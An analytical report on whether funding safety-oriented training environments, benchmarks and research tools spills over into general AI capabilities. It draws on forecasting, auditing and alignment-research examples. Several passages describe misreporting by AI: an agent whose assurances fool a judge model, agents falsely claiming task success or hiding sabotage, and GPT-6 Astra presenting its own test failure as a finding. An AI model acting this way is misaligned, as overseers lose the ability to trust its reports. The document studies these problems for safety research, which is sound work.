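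Jain and colleagues studied a related problem, choosing the best of 26 attempts at the same programming task. Choosing with generated tests solved 43.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing with a model that judged the attempts solved 42.8%, and combining the two solved 51.0%. The judge relied partly on what the agent had written about its own work, and its result fell to 37.6% when it was given only the final code. In one case it approved a faulty fix while attending mainly to the agent's assurances that the fix worked.

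If a safety project found a reliable way to stop a judge from being fooled like this, developers in almost every field could use it. AuditBench's grader is easier to get right because it compares predictions with a known answer, but less of it can be reused. Grading open-ended alignment research would require a judge that can distinguish good work from persuasive work, which developers also need for grading consulting reports or scientific analysis. But better defences against cheating also have a safety benefit, because they make a model less likely to learn to cheat.

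### Recorded attempts

Each run of an agent leaves a record, and other models can learn by imitating the successful runs, as Surge AI's Qwen model did. The R2E-Gym and SWE-smith researchers both used this method. The SWE-smith researchers trained an open model on 5,016 successful attempts by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising the open model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 33.4 points to 40.2%. They released the records along with the tasks.

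Such records are most useful to developers whose models are weaker than the one that produced them. Anthropic would have learned little from them, and attempts by a 2025 model are less useful to any developer now. One environment founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers tend to be more interested in imitation than in reinforcement learning, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Released records therefore mostly help those developers catch up.

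Records of an agent's work may be less useful for training agents that run in different software. Alibaba found that models trained on attempts from one agent program did not transfer strongly to others, especially from OpenHands to SWE-agent. Records of an auditor using specialised tools to examine a model's internal activity would probably be even less useful for ordinary programming, while records of an agent designing and debugging experiments would be more useful. A funder can reduce reuse by asking grantees to publish their results but withhold the full records, although other safety researchers then lose access to them too.

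### Benchmarks as targets

A public benchmark can influence training even if no developer trains on its tasks. *SWE-smith* also introduced SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of 300 bug fixes in nine languages other than Python. Open Philanthropy's money supported this benchmark, at least in part. Alibaba used it, alongside SWE-bench Verified, to measure how its model improved with more training on coding-agent data, and reported the final model's performance on both.

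Developers can also use benchmarks more directly, both to select models and to train them. The FC-SWE researchers chose which saved version of their model to report partly by its performance on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The Surge AI datasets used to train Nemotron 3.5 Super include coding tasks in the style of SWE-bench, graded by the same kinds of hidden test. For another of these datasets, the trainers used an existing benchmark's grading prompt to produce rewards. The trainers removed tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks, but the model still practised on very similar ones.

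Benchmarks of AI research could be especially attractive targets, since progress on them might speed up AI development. Under the same call, Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $863,143 for a benchmark of AI research and development, in a project led by Arvind Narayanan. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* records another $1,052,500 for evaluations of how much agents can speed up such work. The ability to do AI research is also among those a safety funder most wants to detect early.

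The funder noted in *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, its slides for prospective applicants, that not releasing a benchmark could sometimes reduce "capabilities externalities". Withholding a benchmark would keep developers from optimising for it, but it would also make the results harder for outsiders to check, and the programme was meant to help people with different views agree. Developers can also write their own tests, but a donor's benchmark gives companies a shared measure for comparing themselves in public, which is the part most likely to encourage competition.

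### Coordinal's attempt to automate safety research

The start-up Coordinal shows how a tool for safety research can become a tool for AI research in general. The company, which raised $125,000 in 2025, set out to build a platform where researchers could request a safety experiment in ordinary language. The system would then set up a sandbox, write and run the code, and return a report with a record of its steps.

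In early 2026, Coordinal's founder tested its platform on RE-Bench to prove that it worked. RE-Bench is a set of seven AI research engineering tasks, not specific to safety, from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Over a month, using about $30,000 of computing, Coordinal's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, on a scale where 1 matches the reference solution. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, stayed the same, so the gain came from the software around it and from fixes to the testing set-up.

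This would have been substantial spillover to a developer that lacked comparable software. But newer models soon matched or beat the results, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code came to do much of what Coordinal's earlier tools had done. Coefficient Giving declined a $1 million proposal in April 2026, and Coordinal wound down. Its founder concluded that leading developers build most tools of this kind anyway, faster than an outside group can. That limits both the spillover and the safety benefit of such tools.

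### Where the people go

Developers may find staff harder to replace than software. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that subject experts were easier to find than people who could manage them and keep task quality high as production grew. One interviewee suggested that the best task designers are probably people who have made benchmarks that others use. A grant for a safety environment gives staff this experience, which they can take to a developer or an environment company when the grant ends.

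Mechanize is the best-known example of staff moving from safety-funded work to general AI development. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded it in 2025 after working at Epoch AI, which has received much of its money from safety funders. The company builds reinforcement learning environments and sells them to AI developers. Its stated goal is to automate all work, which its founders argue would bring enormous economic growth. They did not present it as a safety project, so their case shows expertise moving out of a safety-funded institute but is little evidence on whether safety environments themselves get reused. They might also have entered the business without their time at Epoch.

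Ryan Kidd, who helps run the safety research training programme MATS, could name only two companies from the AI safety community that sold reinforcement learning data, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. Kidd made this comparison in late 2025, in the discussion under Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and was much more sceptical about encouraging new safety organisations, replied that the low number was to be expected because selling environments had only recently become very profitable. Habryka offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one or two years.

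About half of that period has passed, and nobody seems to have published an updated count. The original was an informal tally from memory, and Kidd expected there to be other start-ups that set back AI safety. The tally also gives every organisation equal weight, although one successful supplier could affect AI development more than dozens of small non-profits affect safety. It leaves out people who learn to build environments on a safety grant and then take a job at a developer, which is probably more common than founding a company.

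## What makes a skill favour safety

Training a model to audit other models or do alignment research will probably improve some of its other abilities too. A funder therefore needs to pick skills that help safety work more than they help everything else. Researchers have suggested several ways to recognise such skills. Each helps identify some good candidates, but none is reliable alone. The hardest cases depend on whether training can give a model good judgement in one field without improving its judgement in others.

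### Counting the days gained

A safety-favouring skill is one whose earlier arrival helps safety work more than it helps AI development in general. One way to make this exact is to count days. Suppose AI systems become useful for safety research on one date and dangerous on a later one, with a lead of L days between them. If an environment brings the first date forward by s days and the second by d days, the new lead is

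L′ = L + s − d

The skill favours safety if s is larger than d. If s is 3 and d is 1, danger arrives a day sooner but researchers get two more days of work with AI help. If both are 1, danger still arrives a day sooner, but researchers get no extra days of work with AI help.

Both pairs of numbers come from a discussion of *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), in which the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued for work to reduce "slop", meaning AI output that looks good but is wrong. One commenter thought such work might bring useful abilities forward by three days for every day it brought danger forward. The safety researcher Steve Byrnes put the ratio at one to one, and said that alignment researchers might then just as well hibernate for six months and go back to work.

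In replies, Demski accepts that reducing slop would speed up capabilities, but rejects placing safety and capabilities on a single scale. Demski imagines researchers who discover how to make a model apply what it knows consistently, but keep the method secret to avoid advancing capabilities. Two years later, a sloppier model proposes safety measures that are very convincing but inadequate. Everyone adopts them, and humanity dies out. In this story, secrecy gained time, but the AI help available during that time was worse than useless.

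The day count can account for this if the first date is when AI help becomes reliable, rather than when it becomes persuasive. Without a remedy for slop, that date might come after the dangerous one, and L would be negative. Defining the first date this way makes s much harder to estimate, because persuasive help is easy to mistake for reliable help.

### Five tests and their exceptions

Since nobody can measure s and d in advance, a funder has to rely on indirect tests. The simplest is to ask whether safety work needs the skill more than other AI work does, judged by the proportional speed-up rather than the total hours saved. A skill that makes safety researchers 20% faster and other AI researchers 5% faster helps safety catch up, even if the second group is fifty times larger.

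Avoiding flattery does well on this test. If an assistant praises a bad idea for raising a benchmark score, the researcher soon finds out because the score doesn't rise. Much alignment research has no such score, so the bad idea can survive. Demski (2024), in *LLMs for Alignment Research*, complained that models agreed enthusiastically with everything and repeated the user's own points. But safety researchers' strong need for a skill doesn't limit how much it helps others. For example, an AI judge that other models cannot fool would be as useful to developers as to safety researchers.

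A funder can also look for bottlenecks in safety work. If running experiments takes 60% of a project's time and writing analysis code takes 10%, making the code instant shortens the project by only 10%, while doubling the speed of the experiments shortens it by 30%. BlueDot gives three examples of frustrations with AI tools that researchers might log: a model invents citations, cannot trace a signal through another model's internals, or needs ten exchanges to understand a codebase. All three delay safety work, but only the tracing problem is specific to it. Fixing the other two would help almost every academic and programmer. BlueDot also warns against "general capabilities dressed up in safety language".

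Under Byrnes's stricter version of this test, the skill should remove an obstacle to safety work without removing the main obstacle to dangerous AI. Byrnes's example of something that passes is JargonBot, a tool that explains unfamiliar terms to LessWrong readers. It is very unlikely to hasten dangerous AI, but Byrnes thinks it helps safety only slightly.

A low transfer ratio is an attractive criterion because researchers can measure it. The interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a small open model, to make fewer false statements, using readings of the model's internal activity as the reward. False statements fell by 58% when the model ran with the same kind of monitoring, and Goodfire found no side effects on other abilities, which is what a funder would hope to see. However, the ratio doesn't measure what people do with the trained skill itself. Training a model to write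 faster code for AI chips might leave its scores in law and customer service unchanged while making every later training run cheaper. Researchers also can't measure the ratio until somebody has built the environment and trained a model on it.

Another test is whether the market will supply the skill soon. When Demski wrote in 2024, models were useful for programming but produced "garbage" on the mathematical and philosophical side of AI safety, perhaps partly because they had seen much less of it in training. Few customers were asking for it, which made it a natural target for donors. But such neglect may not last. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so a donor who had paid in 2024 to improve mathematical proof in general would have subsidised work developers were about to do anyway. A neglected skill also doesn't necessarily favour safety. Few companies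 would pay for a model that revives forgotten machine-learning ideas from the 1990s, but the ideas might be as useful for capabilities as for safety.

The remaining test is whether the skill can work without greater autonomy. Demski thinks developers and customers are both biased towards AI that takes a request and delivers a finished product. Finished products are easier to collect as training data, and AI that does the whole job appeals to whoever controls the budget. Demski would prefer AI that collaborates with the user. When Demski's brother told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was thinking of making a role-playing game, it produced a long list of generic advice. He already had a specific idea, and it would have been more useful for the chatbot to ask about it.

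This test has some merit, because a model that becomes better at asking questions gains less general agentic capability than one that learns to work alone for a week. But a model could give superb advice on designing the next generation of AI without any autonomy. The test would also exclude some useful safety work, since checking thousands of versions of a model for hidden faults probably requires agents that can run most of an audit themselves.

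### Trying the tests on hard cases

The table gives rough judgements on five skills. "Unclear" mostly means that the answer depends on how someone builds the environment.

| Skill | Safety needs it more | Holds safety work up | Low transfer | Market neglects it | Needs no extra autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Python coding | No | Partly | No | No | Unclear |
| Using an interpretability library | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
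| Finding facts on Wikipedia | No | No | Unlikely | No | Unclear |
| Reporting honestly whether a task is finished | Somewhat | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes |
| Judging conceptual questions | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Partly | Yes |

The first two rows are BlueDot's examples. BlueDot considers Python coding a general capability, but thinks that teaching models to use TransformerLens, a software library for examining the internal activity of language models, removes an obstacle specific to safety. The distinction is sensible, but the two skills overlap. To find out which part of a small model performs some function, an agent has to write ordinary Python, debug it, choose an experiment and avoid reading too much into the result. Only the library's commands and some facts about how language models work are specific to interpretability, and a strong model could learn many of the commands from the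 manual.

The builder can shift the balance towards safety, for example by supplying working code and scoring only the model's choice of experiment and its conclusion. The model would then get less practice at programming and more at interpretation. But interpretability is also useful outside safety. Goodfire's readings of internal activity cost about a ninetieth as much per intervention as using a second model as a judge, and a cheaper training signal is valuable to any developer, whatever it is training a model to do.

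Oliver Habryka has described a hypothetical environment that would teach a model to navigate Wikipedia. Its makers would sell it as a safety project on the grounds that it reduces false statements. Habryka considers this purely capabilities work, and expects most environments sold as safety-related to end up as generic training data. The tests support his view of the Wikipedia environment, because finding and combining information is useful in nearly every job and free software for training models to search Wikipedia already exists.

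WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions, is a real precedent. Its project lead said the motivation was to explore truthfulness and ways of supervising AI. Habryka thought reinforcement learning on the internet was about the worst direction AI could take. Both can be right, since the researchers' motives don't determine what the model learns. Goodfire's experiment had the same goal as the imaginary Wikipedia environment, but rewarded the model according to signs of error in its own activity instead of teaching it to look things up. The experiment's spillover is probably smaller, but it still does poorly on the market test because customers want fewer false statements too.

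Honestly reporting whether a task is finished is a stronger example of a skill that favours safety. Models often say they have succeeded when they have not, and these false claims can hide more serious deception. In an invented example, agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and carelessly claim false success in 5% of them, while one other false claim is a lie to conceal sabotage. Investigators who check every false claim have 501 cases to examine. If training cuts the careless claims to 0.1% of tasks, they have only 11, so each case is about 45 times as likely to be the one concealing sabotage.

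Customers also want models to report accurately whether a job is done, so developers have a reason to train this skill themselves. Its spillover depends on what the environment rewards. An environment could include many impossible tasks and give full marks whenever the model's report matches a hidden test's result, even if the model failed the task. That would mainly teach the model to assess its own work. But an agent that recognises its failures can try again, so some gain in general ability seems unavoidable. Another drawback, which the five tests do not cover, is that a better-behaved model may make its developer look more competent than it is, and so remove early warnings that might have prompted stronger precautions.

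### Can a model learn judgement for one field only?

Judgement on conceptual questions that are hard to check is the most important and most difficult of these cases. One example is judging whether there is a sound argument that a training method will remain safe in much more capable systems. Experiments on present systems cannot fully settle this, and people may eventually rely on AI for the answer. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, thinks safety researchers have invested too little in making AI better at such work. Greenblatt also thinks it is harder to avoid advancing AI in general when helping AI systems take over safety research than when working on the risks that arise before that point.

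Demski wants models to have better judgement because of how they fail. Demski pictures an AI's abilities as a landscape, with easier tasks near the centre and harder ones further out. A sloppy model performs very well up to some distance and then falls off a cliff. People test it on the tasks they can check, see excellent work and assume that it remains competent beyond the edge. Better judgement would turn the cliff into a slope, giving people more warning. Demski also expects it to speed up capabilities progress, because it would make the model good at many more things.

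Byrnes believes the main obstacle to dangerous superintelligence is that AI cannot yet form coherent and correct understandings of arbitrary complex subjects. On that view, better conceptual judgement is what makes AI dangerous. Byrnes also argued that progress towards superintelligence will bring this ability anyway, and that superintelligence would follow it after about the same time whether the ability came tomorrow or in 20 years. Developing the ability sooner would therefore not give people longer to use it before superintelligence arrives. The argument would fail if another obstacle, such as a shortage of computing power, were serious now but would fade later, since getting the ability early would then allow more time to use it. Byrnes doubts that such an obstacle exists.

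The disagreement partly depends on whether judgement is one general ability or something a model learns field by field. Thane Ruthenis, writing after the Navier–Stokes result, argues that models remain very poor at conceptually new work even when they solve enormous problems with existing ideas. Ruthenis thinks they may still improve if developers hire enough scientists to teach them research taste, at a pace that would depend on the supply of data. If so, examples from alignment researchers could give safety a lead that examples from chip designers would not. This evidence is indirect, because producing a new idea differs from judging whether an argument is sound, but it makes Byrnes's one-to-one ratio less certain.

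### Training on safety researchers' feedback

In a 2024 essay, Demski proposes a practical way to teach this kind of judgement. AI engineers would work alongside safety researchers and build tools for them, and the researchers would give detailed feedback. A researcher might highlight a flawed passage in a model's answer and choose or write a correction. The system would then suggest an amendment to its written principles to prevent similar mistakes, and show examples of how its answers would change. The researcher could revise the amendment until the effects looked right.

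Demski wants the researchers to have their own approach to safety, separate from making AI useful for safety research. Otherwise a project might keep improving its research assistant without anyone knowing what research the assistant is for.

One commenter objected that people planning data centres or researching reinforcement learning would also like an AI that could collaborate on complex topics, so the proposal seemed like building a very generally useful AI and hoping that the right people would use it first. Demski replied that feedback from safety researchers would mainly make the AI better at helping with safety research, and that the project would explicitly check that this remained true. Demski conceded that the feedback tools could serve any field, and that the objection did apply to another idea in the essay, training models to work with software that checks mathematical proofs.

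Another reader worried that a collaborative AI might multiply everyone's efforts equally, which would be harmful if more people worked on capabilities than on safety. Demski agreed and said this is why the system should be especially helpful for safety research.

Demski's observations make the reply less reassuring. Anthropic trained Claude to know some basic facts about itself, including that the company had used a method called Constitutional AI. In Demski's conversations, Claude recommended Constitutional AI as the solution to almost any alignment problem. The training method may have caused some of this enthusiasm. But if the effects of a small amount of training can spread this far, feedback on alignment essays may change how a model reasons about everything else. The promise to keep checking is therefore the most valuable part of the proposal. A project that measured how much the model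 helped with capabilities research after each round could stop when the safety advantage disappeared.

### The transfer dilemma

An environment is useful only if what a model learns there carries over to real safety work. An auditor that can find only planted faults, or an assistant that can interpret only toy models, does not make real systems safer. But if the skill carries over because the model has become more persistent and more careful with evidence, those habits will probably improve its programming too. A funder who insists on very little transfer to capabilities such as programming may therefore get an environment that does not help with real safety work either.

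A skill favours safety when training it improves real safety work much more than it improves other work. Suppose training raises a model's success rate by 20 percentage points on planted faults (the trained task), 10 on real audits and 4 on programming. Half the trained gain then transfers to real audits and a fifth to programming. The funder wants a large gap between those two fractions. Knowledge of the usual signs of hidden objectives would widen the gap, while general persistence would raise both fractions.

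Funders can make an environment favour safety more by paying for tasks that closely resemble real safety work, such as auditing models whose faults a developer has since understood, so that the skill transfers more easily. They can also prefer environments that teach specialised knowledge, on the assumption that developers' other training already supplies most of the general habits.

A developer could also train an auditor by adjusting only a small additional set of weights, as Surge AI did, and use those weights only for auditing. Any gain in programming would then stay out of its main products. But if the auditing tasks improved programming a lot, the developer would have a strong incentive to add them to its main training.

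These measures work best for safety problems that people can already recognise and grade. They help much less with judging systems more capable than any human, because a model must then generalise from questions people can grade to questions they can't. Some very hard tasks have known answers, such as predicting the result of an experiment that researchers have run but not published, but a model that does this well would also be excellent at capabilities research. It may therefore be largely impossible to train models for the most advanced safety work without also advancing capabilities.

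### The tension between uptake and additionality

The second dilemma is that developers will probably soon train a skill they want without a donor's help, but may ignore an environment for a skill they don't want. A grant's effect depends on how likely a developer is to use the environment and how much sooner the skill arrives as a result.

The following invented figures show why the most promising skills lie somewhere in between:

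| Kind of skill | Chance of use | Months gained if used | Average months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercially valuable | 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Useful to developers but low on their list | 40% | 6 | 2.4 |
| Of no interest to developers | 5% | 12 | 0.6 |

Spillover through training depends on the same two factors, so grants in the first and last rows are more likely to waste money than to do much harm. Grants in the middle row offer the most benefit, and they are also the ones for which it matters most that the skill favours safety.

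Safety researchers have had a similar argument about training methods. A sceptic suggested that developers would find any easy method that improved their models and ignore any that did not. A defender pointed to MONA, which rewards a model for taking steps that an overseer approves of, rather than for the eventual results of those steps. The defender expected a developer's first attempt at MONA to work badly, especially if made only after problems had appeared, but thought earlier work on how to give the approval could make the method good enough to adopt. The sceptic partly agreed.

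The same reasoning applies to environments that are useful but hard to build, such as those that need realistic models with hidden faults. A developer's safety team might use an existing environment even if its managers wouldn't spare the staff to build one. BlueDot advises builders to make their work easy to run and to help companies use it. It also thinks companies will pay for good environments, perhaps starting with about 100 problems. A company's offer to pay the full cost would be good evidence that it would use the environment, but would also suggest that the donor's money was unnecessary. A better sign is a safety team that would use the environment for free but has no budget for it.

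Some safety skills don't need a leading developer. A non-profit could train an open model to audit and then use the auditor itself, as long as it had access to the systems it wanted to examine. When Demski wrote in 2024, individuals and small groups could not train models of more than about 40 billion parameters, but by 2026 companies such as Surge AI were training much larger open models. Training its own auditor would let the non-profit avoid the uptake problem and, unless it published its environment, keep the training out of the most advanced models. However, the auditor may be weaker than the systems it has to examine.

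## Forecasting, auditing and alignment research compared

Forecasting, auditing and alignment research differ in how easily an environment can score them. It can score a forecast once the outcome is known, and it can check an auditor's answer if the organisers planted the fault. A plan for alignment research has no known answer, so another model usually has to mark it. Researchers have trained models to forecast better and to write better research plans, but published work on auditing has mostly tested models without training them. The training studies rarely check whether the model also improved at unrelated work, which is what a funder worried about spillover would most like to know.

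### Scoring a forecast

In a forecasting task, the model estimates the probability that something will happen by a given date. The grader is a formula, and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives a simple one.

 The reward for a forecast is

R = −(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error is called the Brier score. Lower scores are better, so the minus sign turns the score into a reward.

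Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that two countries will sign a treaty this year. The table shows the Brier score for three possible forecasts.

| Forecast | Score if they sign | Score if they don't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Whatever the true probability, the honest forecast has the best average score. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p has an average score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. A reward for correctness alone lacks this property. Forecasts of 70% and 100% both predict a signature and would both be right 70% of the time, so the reward would not discourage overconfidence.

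The training algorithm can undo this benefit. GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's scores, so with only two attempts the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1. Suppose an event has a true chance of 20%, and the model forecasts 10% in one attempt and 20% in the other. The 10% forecast scores better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is four times out of five. Its average advantage is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, although it is the worse forecast. Without the division, the rare cases when the event happens count for more because the two scores are further apart, and the 20% forecast comes out slightly ahead on average.

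This may be one reason why some trained forecasters become too extreme. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after enough training, and treats this as a likely sign that the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly. It suggests remedies such as stopping training early. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast the same question on successive dates, includes an experiment on GRPO's normalisation.

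### What forecasting training has achieved

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* uses a small model, with 14 billion parameters. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained with outcome-based rewards matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier scores improved by a modest 5 to 10% in two early studies by Turtel and colleagues, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting*. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18.

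Later work used more questions and went beyond yes-or-no answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 50,000 forecasting questions and another 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For most of the questions, the model had to give a specific answer, such as the winner of an election, and its confidence in that answer.

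The Brier score alone worked less well here. It barely rewards a correct answer given with low confidence, so it provides little incentive to find a good guess on a hard question. The researchers added a fixed bonus for correct answers. The model then answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples and made low-confidence guesses on hard questions instead. Accuracy was higher than with the Brier score alone, and the Brier score on the validation questions was just as good.

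When a model trains on past questions, the answers may already be in the text it learned from. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this problem by using questions about events that have not happened yet. The agent searches for evidence, makes a forecast and receives its reward once the outcome is known. The researchers trained an agent for eight consecutive days, tested a saved copy from each day on the same 500 questions, and found that the training improved its predictions.

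None of this work shows whether training a model to forecast would make it better at programming or office tasks. The closest evidence is that the 8-billion-parameter model's calibration also improved on popular benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. Better calibration could help an agent detect when its work needs checking. But a model that correctly predicts it will probably fail a task is no better at doing it, so this kind of spillover seems fairly limited.

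Search is a more likely route for spillover. FutureWorld treats the agent's search queries as actions to improve, so the agent practises finding information as well as weighing it. *Advancing Event Forecasting* describes good search and reasoning as the ultimate goal of forecasting training. As with Habryka's imagined Wikipedia environment, those abilities would be useful far outside the stated purpose. A funder could reduce the spillover by supplying each question with a fixed set of articles, but the forecaster would then depend on someone else to find the evidence.

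Investors have an obvious use for forecasts. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers the eleven fields its creators consider most valuable for the best AI models, two of which are finance and quantitative trading. However, according to the survey of forecasting agents, the model trained on tens of thousands of news-based questions has not been shown to succeed with real money or in tournaments against experts. Commercial demand may also leave gaps, since traders have little reason to pay for questions such as whether governments will verify an AI treaty ten years from now.

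### Auditing: plenty of tests, little training

Nobody seems to have published a comparable training result for auditing, and AuditBench tested its auditor but did not train it. Computing costs would not be a large obstacle to making more training targets. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training a small additional set of weights for a single pass through the data, so many targets can share one underlying model, and a new target needs much less computing than a new model would.

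However, the method used to plant a behaviour can make that behaviour easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that tools for reading a model's internal activity do particularly well on some models trained on invented documents. They varied their planting methods so that the benchmark would depend less on any one. The problem would be worse in training, because reinforcement learning would reward an auditor for recognising traces of the planting method, which would do little for safety if the auditor learned nothing about real faults.

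Researchers could test for this by training an auditor on targets made in one way and testing it on targets made in another. They could also test it on faults that arose by accident in ordinary training and that a developer later understood. An auditor that improved on all of these would probably have learned to investigate, rather than just a trick that works on the kind of target it was trained on.

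Auditing is mostly general investigation. An auditor has to think of possible faults, choose a test that would distinguish between them, notice odd results and decide when it has enough evidence, much as a programmer does when looking for a bug. The knowledge specific to auditing includes how models come to hide things, what their refusals look like and how to read the output of interpretability tools. AuditBench's agent fell short mostly in the general investigative skills.

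Coding matters less in AuditBench, because the agent talks to the target and uses tools the researchers built for it. A professional auditor would also need to write programs that send thousands of messages, compare versions of a model and analyse the results. A more realistic environment would therefore teach more programming, unless its builders supplied that software, as they could for interpretability tasks.

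Funders could also improve auditing by paying for tools instead of training the auditor. The best tool in AuditBench raised the agent's success rate by 22.5 percentage points without changing the agent's weights. Spending on such tools can't cause transfer, though developers might still reuse the software. Tools are therefore a better first purchase than an environment for a funder whose main concern is spillover.

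Demand for auditing comes mainly from safety teams, which are growing. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment, measured in working weeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Alignment is also one of the eleven fields in GDPx, and 14 specialised data companies helped to make its 206 tasks. This shows that commercial suppliers have begun to make tasks that a donor might otherwise have funded, but not how much developers pay for alignment tasks or how many of those tasks involve auditing.

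### Training a model to plan research

Alignment research is harder to turn into an environment because it includes so many activities. The best-developed training method covers only one of them, writing a research plan. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns each scientific paper into a task. The question comes from the paper's goal and background, and the marking criteria come from its method and experiments. For a paper on detecting deception in language models, the task might be to propose a way to tell whether a model believes its own statements. The criteria might include comparing deception with honest mistakes and testing the method on a second model.

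A judging model then checks the plan against each criterion. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses such lists to train general research assistants. Its judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and some criteria carry more weight than others. Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a plan fully meets the first, half meets the second and misses the third. Its weighted average is (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or about 0.67.

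Wang and colleagues draw questions and grading criteria from separate sources because a model can otherwise earn marks by rewording the question. They found that 3.7% of their criteria leaked into the question, compared with 12 to 34% in existing datasets. Models trained on their 20,000 tasks won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, while models trained the same way on a rival dataset won 28.2%.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a similar method. Human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the machine-learning goals they considered. Training on papers from one field also improved plans in others, which is the most direct evidence of spillover for any of the three skills. If training on medical papers can improve plans in another science, training on alignment papers will probably improve plans for making AI more capable.

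Both methods take their criteria from the work described in published papers, so a model learns to propose similar research. That is reasonable in a field with proven methods, but alignment researchers disagree about which approaches could work on much more capable systems. In alignment, the training may therefore teach the model to repeat a mistake that many papers share. Neither method teaches a model to carry out the research it proposes.

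### What separates alignment research from AI research

Much of the daily work in alignment research is the same as in other AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sets out the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher, which it says could also be an automated alignment researcher. A follow-up with the same title, published on 18 November, reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

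The table combines the company's summary with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). It mixes broad categories with narrower tasks, so some rows may overlap.

| Work | Completed unaided (%) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
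| Answering technical questions | 72 |
| Communication | 69 |
| Analysis | 58 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29 |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25 |

Nearly everything in the table is as useful for alignment research as for capabilities research. Somebody has to monitor a training run whether its purpose is to make a model more honest or better at chemistry. An environment that taught these tasks would speed up both kinds of research, and OpenAI's agents are already improving at them quickly without a donor's help. OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from researchers handing over different tasks as the agents improved.

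If agents complete only 29% of the work of building environments unaided, skilled people are still a bottleneck, and a grant that pays for them adds work a developer can't yet get from its own models. That advantage may not last long at the current rate of progress.

Alignment research has a stronger claim to be distinct in its ideas and judgement. OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind their work on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though models helped carry them out. Some researchers in pre-training, the stage where a model learns from large amounts of text, said they had developed ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent. This is weak evidence that AI is contributing ideas to capabilities research first, because it rests on a few people's accounts and post-training researchers also gave people all the credit.

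Epoch AI has tested judgement more directly, by giving models its own employees' work and marking the results by the same standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in the October round met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

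In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models under test too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The same mistake would be serious in safety research, because an auditor that made it would report a flaw in its own test as a flaw in the target.

The November round covered six models, and none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

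The 17-point gap suggests that skill at this kind of work can vary a lot between models of similar general ability. This is mildly encouraging for efforts to train research judgement without raising other capabilities, though the index may miss some general abilities that matter at work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for the method in *Training AI Co-Scientists* because it uses the original model to grade the trained model's plans. The human experts' preferences suggest that a detailed list of criteria can partly make up for such bias.

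Capabilities research needs the same judgement. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented and the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. An environment that taught agents to choose better experiments would be valuable for alignment, but it would also address one of the main weaknesses that now limit automated AI development.

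### A model that can do the work but doesn't

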